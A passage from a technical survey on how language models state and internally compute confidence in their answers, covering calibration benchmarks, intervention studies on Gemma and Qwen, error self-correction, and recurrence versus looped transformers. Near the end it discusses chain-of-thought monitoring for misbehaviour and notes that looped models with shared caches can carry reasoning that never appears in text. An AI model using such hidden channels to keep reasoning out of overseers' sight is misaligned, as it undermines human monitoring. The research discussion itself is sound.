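| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the team kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from the finding that people are less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. On trivia, even with a single guess, stated confidence was better calibrated than the sampled share for all five models. Calibration was worst on the misconception questions with nearly every method. GPT-4's calibration error on those questions was 0.445 for the sampled share and still 0.198 with four guesses.

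Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities. It was not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the common summary that "stated confidence is better than probabilities" is too strong. They measured how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are dropped, on a scale where 1 is best. On trivia, switching from the sampled share to stated confidence with one guess lowered this score from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama.

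The wording of the request also matters. Calibration error on science questions rose from 0.234 to 0.340 when GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its confidence in a second reply. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't reliably help. Phrases such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers, provided that someone had worked out what probability each phrase stood for. GPT-4's error was 0.148 using the probabilities that 123 people gave the phrases in a survey, but 0.028 using the model's own measured accuracy for each phrase.

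*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Most pairs of answers therefore tie, so the score can't rank them. In these models, the entropy of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. This finding limits how far the 2023 result extends but doesn't contradict it, because that result was about calibration in mostly larger models with more careful prompts. Training can improve the figures a model states.

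### Stated confidence in newer models

Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 generations on 200 multiple-choice questions that were written for the benchmark and kept private. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100.

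Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Opus used the whole range of probabilities and was right more often when it stated higher ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, though several of them were reasonably accurate. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

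The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as the quality of the confidence figures, so these results should be compared with care. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If each had given their overall accuracy as the confidence figure for every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's figures therefore better separated right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a weak baseline.

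Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested stated P(IK) on research mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. After an audit removed 13 problems, the model attempted the other 87. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, about the same as Gemma 3 27B's when judging its answers to much easier questions. The comparison slightly disadvantages the newer model, because it had already excluded the conjectures it thought it had little chance of settling and so had to rank a narrower set.

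### Declining to answer

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

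The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the benchmark's results page is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

OpenAI's models had been much worse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the later 59% doesn't show that the models got worse again.

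A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes next after the two Gemini models, at 8%. A model can also have a high rate when most of its answers are right. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 20 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 68. The first model's rate is 60% and the second's is 15%, but when they answer, the first is right 87% of the time and the second only 63%. GPT-6.2 Astra may be closer to the first model, since only Claude Fable 5.2 has higher accuracy.

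The hallucination rate measures willingness to abstain, which is different from calibration. AA-Omniscience also has a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, an answer with a probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 0.5. To maximise that score, a perfectly calibrated model with a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should answer them all. It would get about 30 wrong and decline none, for a hallucination rate of 100%. If the same model withheld every answer below 80% confidence, it would decline all 100 questions and its rate would be zero, with its calibration unchanged.

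## What happens inside the network when it judges an answer

A model that has answered "Sydney" may, when asked, rate its answer "highly likely" to be right. There are two hypotheses about when the network computes that rating. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the network doesn't evaluate the answer until the request arrives. The last position in the prompt then attends back to the question and the answer and computes a rating from them. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the network evaluates an answer as soon as the answer ends, whether or not a request follows. The result stays in the key-value cache, where later positions can read it through attention.

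Causal attention makes the hypotheses testable because the position right after the answer can't use information from the later request for a rating. If changing the activation at that position changes the rating, the network had computed something about confidence before the request.

### Interventions on Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, a list of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The model had to name a level without reasoning first. The most important positions are the newline directly after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. The token after the newline served as a control, since an intervention that merely disturbs the network should do about as much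 damage there as at the newline.

The team intervened in five ways:

- **Steering.** They averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction couldn't simply separate right from wrong. Adding it raised the stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting it lowered the confidence.
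- **Patching.** They replaced the vectors that represent the answer's tokens at the input with averages from other questions, and the ratings fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer to see how much confidence came back.
- **Noising.** They left the answer intact but replaced one activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions.
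- **Swapping.** They moved an activation from one question to another. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence showed how much disruption comes from foreign content alone.
- **Attention blocking.** They stopped one position from attending to another across 12 consecutive layers.

| Intervention | At the newline | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Ratings shift, most in layers 21–25 | Ratings shift, most in layers 30–35 |
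| Patching | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 |
| Noising | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Ratings move towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | The same, in later layers |
| Attention blocking | About 20% of ratings change if it can't read the answer (layers 22–28) | About 21% change if it can't read the newline (layers 30–36) |

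In the first four tests, the same intervention on the token after the newline had no effect. Steering also failed at the first token of the answer but worked at the last one, so the evaluation seems to begin as the answer ends. The near-complete recovery at the colon is unsurprising, because the last layer's activation there directly produces the rating. The order of the effects is more informative, since every intervention took effect at the newline several layers before it took effect at the colon. This is expected if the colon position receives information already present at the newline.

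The swaps show that the newline holds more than the content of the answer. When an answer the model had rated highly received the newline activation from a low-confidence question, its rating fell more than in a swap between two high-confidence questions, even though the question and answer had not changed.

Attention blocking gave the most direct evidence against just-in-time computation, but the effects were modest. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking the control token did. Preventing it from attending to the newline also had no effect at first, possibly because the more than a hundred tokens between the two positions in the long prompt relay the signal. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the newline changed 21% of ratings, the figure shown in the table.

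The evidence supports cached retrieval but doesn't show that it is the only route. Tokens within the request could still attend directly to the answer and pass that information on. The prompt also begins by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, which might signal that a judgement is coming. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

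The main pattern held with a numerical scale, with maths and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. It held only partly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, where patching and swapping at the newline worked but noising did not. Information about confidence had built up over the reasoning text and was about as strong at its last token as at the newline, so the model probably had other copies to use.

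### What the stored signal contains

When Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched and noised the position just before the answer, the ratings did not change. That position produces figures like the 0.66 for "Rome", so a rating could have drawn on it too.

Token probabilities also explain little of the model's stated confidence. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the average per token and the lowest value, together accounted for 10% of its variation, and newline activations accounted for a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline holds an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But this evaluation is no more accurate than the probabilities. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability per token.

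Researchers had been inferring correctness from activations for several years before this. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that classifiers trained on activations could tell true statements from false ones with 60 to 80% accuracy. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used the activation at an answer's first token to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether the answer would be right. In Gemma 3, however, probes could predict both correctness and confidence from activations at the token after the newline, even though interventions there had no effect.

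*Circe*, the method of Miao and colleagues, scores correctness from activations without training a probe. In each layer, it measures how the attention module's update changes the output of the perceptron that follows. It then checks how closely the direction of this change matches that of attention updates from earlier layers, because the match tends to be closer when the response is correct. The final score also includes the activations' path through the layers and the average log-probability of the tokens, with weights chosen on development data for each subject area. On maths problems, its average AUROC over five small open models was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.45 for stated confidence, which is slightly worse than guessing. In models like these, the activations contain much information about correctness that stated confidence lacks.

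### Catching and correcting errors

A stored evaluation might let a model notice that it has just given a wrong answer, as well as supply a rating on request. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) study this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also supplies the confidence in it, while in a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation that can disagree with the choice.

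If the software always takes the most likely token, a first-order signal can't rank another answer above the chosen one, because the chosen answer is by definition the one the system favours. The signal can still help detect errors, since the system may give its chosen answer a probability of only 0.2, which is a good reason to doubt it. The argument that a first-order system has no basis for detecting errors is therefore too strong.

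In the experiment, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It was then given each question with its own answer, replied "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. The software always chose the most likely token, so random sampling couldn't explain any improvement in the second answer.

The model approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It rejected roughly 570 of its 1,770 or so wrong first answers, along with about 110 correct ones, so its rejections were right about five times in six. It changed 856 of its wrong answers, including some it had just approved, and about three in ten of these changes produced a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net gain of about 270 answers, or 15% of the original errors. Most errors survived because the model never flagged them, and it couldn't fix most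 of the ones it did flag.

The model was better at judging answers it had not produced. When the team substituted wrong answers of their own, the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, especially if the substitutes were unrelated to the question, and it was less prone to approving every answer. This is consistent with the results of Kadavath and colleagues, whose models had trouble recognising their own wrong answers.

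Stated confidence predicted the model's verdicts much better than log-probabilities. Among the wrong answers, log-probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. A probe on the newline activation at layer 30 did better still. The table compares the probe with the best combination of signals that don't require looking inside the network.

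| What the score predicts | Other signals combined | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a wrong answer gets changed | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the change makes it right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The newline comes before the request for a verdict, so the verdict is nearly settled before the request appears. The last row concerns a different ability, and its AUROC of 0.614, though above chance, is only weak evidence that the network encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. The same test gave 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 in Gemma on a task that asks how two sentences are logically related. However, that task has only three possible labels, so a model that abandons one has two left.

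Interventions showed that the newline signal can drive error detection but isn't necessary for it. After the team corrupted the answer's tokens, the model could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the newline activation at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the lost ability, and restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it. Noising the newline alone had no effect, while noising the last answer token at layer 22 eliminated error detection. At layer 27, noising both did more damage than noising the answer token alone, which suggests that the two positions hold overlapping copies of the signal.

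### Confidence and commitment

The newline probe gets its best results when predicting what the model will say about its answer. A signal that is excellent at this could still be mediocre at predicting whether the answer is true.

Confidence seems to affect what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. The model abstained less often when they steered it towards high confidence and more often when they steered it towards low confidence. The way they chose examples for the steering direction weakens this evidence. They compared the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the direction captures some of the inclination to abstain as well as confidence. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped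 predict abstention beyond what log-probabilities could, although it was worse than log-probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated that discrepancy in eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Averaged across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the original stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. For log-probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

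This difference could arise even if a model's confidence were just a noisy estimate of whether its answer is right. If the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below 0.5, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran took the four models that don't reason before answering and removed from their stated confidence everything that log-probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were just a noisy reading of the same evidence, the remainder would be noise. But it still predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its AUROC for correctness was 0.49. When he instead removed stated confidence from the log-probabilities, the remainder still predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

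The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. At the position right after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Along the abstention probe's direction, the answers fell into two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of them, and the model went on to abstain on 15.3%. At the last token of the question, the abstention probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal appears once the model has answered.

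Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that does not overlap with the log-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. In Gemma 3 the two directions overlapped too much to separate.

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly a sign of how likely the model is to stick to its answer. These tests can't exclude the possibility that it is instead a poor estimate of whether the answer is correct, which Kumaran accepts can still count as confidence. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital would state high confidence and stick to that answer. Either way, a high figure is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

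### A circuit that inflates confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make models confident in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases where this swap sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced which components caused the difference.

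The result was a small circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and the connections between them. It lies mostly in the middle and late layers and acts at the final position of the prompt. In the Qwen model, it contains 3,000 of about 528,000 connections. In both models, keeping only the circuit's connections preserved about 70% or more of the preference for high ratings in these cases, and cutting them removed 74 to 79% of it. The components were largely the same across three sets of questions.

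Steering the ten most important components away from high confidence lowered Qwen's calibration error on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11, and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. Zhao and colleagues measured calibration error and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new ratings separate right from wrong answers any better. Platt scaling, a standard way of adjusting scores after the model has produced them, also lowered Llama's error to 0.01, so the intervention is more useful as evidence about the circuit than as a way to correct it.

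In one control experiment, the Qwen model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect". The team tried replacing this with the correct answer, "politician", and with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Over the whole test, all four kinds of replacement lowered the model's preference for high ratings by similar amounts and implicated largely the same components. The circuit was evidently responding to the loss of the model's own answer, not to the truth of the new one. The cache doesn't record who wrote a token, so the network presumably detects that "architect" fits its own associations better than the alternatives do.

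These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The inflating circuit acts at the final position, where the model converts what it has stored into a rating, so a reasonable evaluation at the newline could still produce a rating that is too high. All the studies that compared stated confidence with token probabilities found that the confidence is not a simple readout of the probabilities. Kumaran also presents the commitment result as compatible with a second-order account, since confidence formed after the choice may draw on cues other than the evidence for the answer. The simplest reading that fits all the results is that the network stores a measure of how well the answer agrees with its own associations. This measure tracks the truth when those associations are sound, but not when the model has wrongly learned "Sydney".

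Researchers still disagree about how much correctness matters. Zhao and colleagues describe the circuit as largely insensitive to it, but they had selected cases in which the correct answer made the model less confident. In cases where the correct answer made it more confident, they found a different circuit that shared none of the ten most important components. They also ran the "priest" and "board game" control only on a 3-billion-parameter model with one question set. Running it on Gemma 3 27B would help to show whether larger models are more sensitive to the truth. The interventions in all these studies used open models with at most 31 billion parameters, mostly on answers a few tokens long. The stored signal may work differently in the largest commercial models, or when the answer is an essay with both right and wrong parts.

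### Checking a result during reasoning

A network can compare a trivia answer only with its own associations, but an arithmetic puzzle often gives it something else to compare an answer with. In small models, researchers have traced this comparison to individual attention heads. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model tries one combination after another and labels each, writing "not 28" after 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and "this works" after 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.

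The check happens in two stages. When the model reaches the right result, 33 of its 576 attention heads give at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Nearly all of these heads are in layer 22 or earlier. Units in the perceptrons of later layers then become active. Some make words like "success" and "correct" more likely, and others make words like "not" and "failed" more likely, often in Chinese. Lee and colleagues converted intermediate activations into vocabulary scores and saw such words emerge in the last few layers, before the model wrote its verdict.

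Disabling just three of these 33 heads, all in layer 17, is enough to stop the checking. The model then almost always marked correct solutions as failures and kept searching, and the "success" units mostly stopped activating. Disabling the units themselves only made the model less certain of its verdict. The heads are therefore necessary for the check, while the units account for only some of the heads' later effects. Lee and colleagues say they found critical components, not a complete circuit. Other ways of scoring the heads identified different small sets that also stopped the check when disabled.

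The check only compares the result with the target. In the same example, the model's first attempt reads 40 − 14 − 20 = 10 − 20 = −10. The first step is wrong, since 40 − 14 is 26, but the model still labels the attempt "not 28", which happens to be true. The comparison also requires the target to be in the prompt, and most questions don't include one.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a similarly superficial check in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short solutions to word problems and judged whether they were valid. An invalid solution might contain the line "5 + 8 = 13" but conclude that Jane has 16 apples. To catch such errors, the models relied on attention heads called consistency heads, which attend strongly from a digit in the conclusion to the same digit in the sum. Other heads respond when the digits differ.

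These heads can't catch an error that appears in both places. If a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, they miss the error because the digits match. Given pairs of solutions, one correct and one with a repeated error like this, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both correctly in only 12% of pairs, because it called most of the wrong solutions valid. Yet when asked to complete the sums, all four models always gave the right result. Replacing the activations of just six consistency heads with those from a solution whose digits didn't match made Qwen reject many more of the repeated errors.

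The order of the layers prevents the models from using what they can compute. In Qwen, the comparison happens in the middle layers, around layer 12, but a probe could read the correct sum only from later ones. Within a forward pass, information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the activation from layer 22, which contained the sum, into layer 1 at the next token, and accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The sums involved only two single-digit numbers, so this bottleneck may not exist in larger models or for other kinds of error.

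A reasoning model can get around the problem by writing the number as text. Once it writes "13", the number enters the first layer as a new token, and every layer can compare it with what came before. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a model that first answers "20 bits", decides to recheck, and gets 19 by converting the number to decimal. The model then notes the discrepancy, goes over its arithmetic, and explains why 20 was wrong. To find the links between these steps, the researchers blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. Blocking the sentence with the decision to recheck strongly affected both the sentence where the conflict appears and the one that resolves it.

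A model that writes out its reasoning can also recover when its internal check fails. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, where they had to disable 351 of 1,920 heads to get a comparable effect. With those heads disabled, the model usually labelled a correct solution as wrong at first, then wrote "Wait", redid the sum and accepted it.

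## How this differs from recurrent networks, and where recurrence has returned

A reasoning model that writes "Wait" and redoes a sum is reading its own earlier text. Older descriptions of self-evaluating networks refer instead to a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next, and sometimes to a second network, called a critic, that scores what the first one does. Most current language models have neither recurrence nor a critic, although some new ones use a form of recurrence.

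### Critics before transformers

The critic came first, and it wasn't recurrent. In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Anderson trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with no feedback except a signal when it failed. One unit chose whether to push the cart left or right. Another unit, the adaptive critic, learned to predict failure from the current positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The controller learned from an internal reward:

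internal reward = rₜ + γpₜ − pₜ₋₁

Here r is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise, p is the critic's prediction of future r, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. When a push made failure less likely, p rose towards zero and the reward was positive, so the controller got useful feedback long before the pole fell.

Schmidhuber combined this kind of learning with recurrent networks. In 1990 he described a recurrent controller paired with a recurrent model that predicted what the controller would sense next, including "pain" signals. Tracing the predicted pain back through the model showed how to change the controller's weights. His self-referential networks of 1993 had extra inputs that measured how well the network was doing and extra outputs that could read and change its weights.

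In 2016, Bahdanau and colleagues trained a recurrent translation system with a recurrent critic. For each possible next word, the critic predicted how much that word would contribute to the final translation's score. The critic needed the reference translation as input. No reference exists once a system is in use, so the critic was used only in training, and the finished translator did not evaluate its own translations.

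Writers often use four words interchangeably for quite different kinds of feedback:

| Word | What goes back in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | The internal state, which the same weights process again | A recurrent network reading a sentence |
| Autoregressive | The chosen token, appended to the text | A transformer writing "Rome" and then the end token |
| Iterative | Any result of the previous round | Software that has a model draft, criticise and redraft a letter |
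| Recursive | The result of applying the same procedure one level down | A model judging its own judgement of an answer |

A chatbot that revises an essay three times is therefore iterative and autoregressive, but the network inside it need not be recurrent.

### The two equations

Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, set out the difference in two formulas, which in simplified notation are:

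recurrent network: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

transformer: hₜ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at step t, hₜ is the vector that the network computes there, and g is the whole network with its fixed weights. After three tokens, the recurrent network has computed g(g(g(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃), where each application of g needs the result of the one inside it. A transformer processes all the positions of a prompt in parallel, so only its layers must run in sequence. Zhang and colleagues call the longest chain of dependent steps the depth of a computation. This depth grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but stays fixed in a transformer.

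Feeding a token back in doesn't necessarily make up for the missing state, because the token contains much less information than the state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Someone who knows the last two numbers can calculate the next with a single addition, but someone who knows only whether each number was above 1,000 has to start again from the beginning.

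The conclusion that an autoregressive model has to reason from scratch at every step is overstated, because the key-value cache preserves intermediate results that later positions can read. One such result is the confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline after an answer. However, a transformer still can't extend a computation beyond its top layer.

The transformer's state depends only on the tokens, so pasted text yields the same activations as text the model wrote. The same is true of a recurrent network if h₀ is always the same, because the nested formula then depends only on x₁, x₂ and x₃. A network could distinguish its own words from someone else's only if something besides the text entered its state, such as the probabilities from which the software drew each token. Schmidhuber's extra inputs for performance also provide information that the text alone would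 not supply.

### One self-check in each network

Suppose the input is a 2,000-word article on Australian history, followed by a question about the country's capital, the answer "Sydney", and a request to judge whether that answer is correct. The article mentions only once, near the start, that parliament moved to Canberra in 1927.

A recurrent network reads the article word by word and keeps updating a state of, say, 1,000 numbers. When it reaches the request, it has only that state to work from. It can compare the sentence about 1927 with "Sydney" if the state still holds a clear trace of that sentence, but if later sentences have overwritten the trace, the network can't reread the article to recover it. The state is the same size after 2,000 words as after 20, and the network has to select what to keep in it before processing the request.

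A transformer can attend to every earlier token when it produces the verdict, so it can use "Canberra" directly, however many words lie in between. But its cache takes up more memory with every token.

Stored results can travel in only two directions, to later positions and to higher layers. In Gemma 3 27B, the evaluation stored at the newline reached the final position only about halfway through the layers. A judgement about that judgement would have to be computed in the remaining layers, and a third would have even fewer. If the model writes "highly likely" as text, the next check can use every layer again, so a long chain of judgements has to be written out in text along the way.

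A feedforward pass goes through the layers once and produces the probabilities for the next token after the last layer, so no layer is left to evaluate them. But a single pass can be enough to evaluate an answer the model has already given, which is usually the ability users want to know about. P(True), for example, comes from one pass over the question and the answer. Later layers can also assess what earlier layers have computed in the same pass, as in the arithmetic puzzle that Lee and colleagues studied. A single pass fails when a check needs more dependent steps than the network has layers for, such as redoing a long calculation.

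### Does written reasoning amount to recurrence?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, approximates the missing recurrence. The model converts part of its internal state into words, then converts them back by reading them. In chess, a model that writes only its next move has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves each time, whereas one that first describes the board can continue from that description. The depth of the computation then grows with the number of steps the model writes.

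To test this, they gave GPT-4 ten tasks, with and without a chain of thought. They compared its accuracy with earlier results by Delétang and colleagues, who had trained small networks separately on each task. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Task | Trained recurrent network | Trained transformer | GPT-4, direct answer | GPT-4, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even or odd? | 100% | 52% | 48% | 92% |
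| Simple modular arithmetic | 100% | 24% | 18% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 62% | 62% | 0% | 88% |
| Sorting | 28% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 50% | 52% | 0% | 56% |

Written steps clearly helped, but the table is weaker evidence about depth. The trained transformer sorted with 92% accuracy despite its fixed number of layers, so a fixed depth can't by itself explain GPT-4's zero on sorting. A low score also doesn't prove that a task is impossible for the architecture. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 how to construct a transformer that correctly decides whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so the failures on that task come from the solutions that training finds. Recurrence wasn't sufficient either. The plain recurrent network did badly on the last three tasks, where it had to remember a whole list or long intermediate results. A recurrent network with an added memory tape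 reversed lists perfectly but scored only 59% on multiplication.

The equivalence is also loose because a token carries much less information than a vector. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 80,000 bits. A model can write thousands of tokens, but they have to include the information that later steps need. Zhang and colleagues accept that a simple chain of thought may leave some of it out. They also limit their claim to models that write natural language. A protein model whose only tokens are the 20 amino acids cannot write down an intermediate result.

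A chain of thought is therefore a recurrence through a narrow channel, alongside the much wider channel of the cache. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that only the narrow channel can carry information from a transformer's later layers back to its earlier ones. They see this as useful for safety, because if a model has to write down its long reasoning, people can read it and watch for signs of misbehaviour. A long self-evaluation likewise has to leave a trace in the text, though a short one need not.

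### Looped transformers

Recurrence has also returned in looped transformers, which send the activations through the same block of layers several times before emitting a token. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs each token through its 22 layers twice. Each token therefore gets 44 layers of computation from 22 layers of weights.

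Apart from the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back, the model stores about half as many weights as an ordinary one with 44 layers, but running it takes about as much computation. Its cache is no smaller either, because the activations differ on the second pass and so do their keys and values. The Nanbeige team tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size but made the model worse. A third pass improved the model, but not by enough to justify the extra computation.

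This is recurrence in the strict sense, since the network computes each new state from the previous one with the same weights. But the recurrence runs through depth rather than time. The network updates the state repeatedly at one token position, and later positions can access it only through attention, as in any transformer.

The idea dates back to Dehghani and colleagues' Universal Transformer of 2018, which applies one layer repeatedly and can let each position stop after a different number of passes. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers loops, and two more produce the output. With 32 passes, the average in training, a token goes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Performance does not drop at 64 passes. The software can also stop the loop early, once two successive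 passes give nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

A team led from the Chinese company ByteDance published Ouro the same year. It makes up to four passes and learns when to stop. After each pass, a small unit called an exit gate computes the probability of stopping there, given that the model hasn't stopped already. Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three passes. The chance of stopping at the first pass is 0.2, at the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at the third 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which leaves 0.16 for the fourth. The software adds up these chances after each pass and stops when the total reaches a threshold the user chooses. A threshold of 0.5 stops this token after two passes, and a threshold of 0.9 lets it run all four.

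An exit gate is a form of self-evaluation built into the architecture, but it measures something different from a confidence score. In a final stage of training, the Ouro team trained the gate to continue when another pass would noticeably improve the prediction of the next token. A model that has firmly but wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would gain nothing from another pass, so its gate should stop early. The gate should also stop early when the model is undecided between two equally good wordings. The number of passes may partly reflect how hard a token is to predict, but there is little reason to expect it to separate right answers from wrong ones. Huginn's stopping rule has the same weakness, because a model can settle on a wrong answer as quickly as on a right one.

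Looping could still help with self-checks. Bertolazzi and colleagues got a small model to catch repeated arithmetic errors by copying the correct sum from a late layer into the first layer at the next token. A looped transformer has a similar path built in, since the output from the top of the block is available to the bottom on the next pass.

One variant removes the limit on depth. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but stores only five sets of keys and values, so that the sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored. The first pass at the next token then reads a result from the sixth pass at the previous token, builds on it over five more passes, and stores the new result for the token after that. The chain of computation grows with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network, without any of it having to appear in the text. Huginn can run with a shared cache like this,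 so the observation by Korbak and colleagues that generated text is the only route back to earlier layers does not hold for every looped model.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

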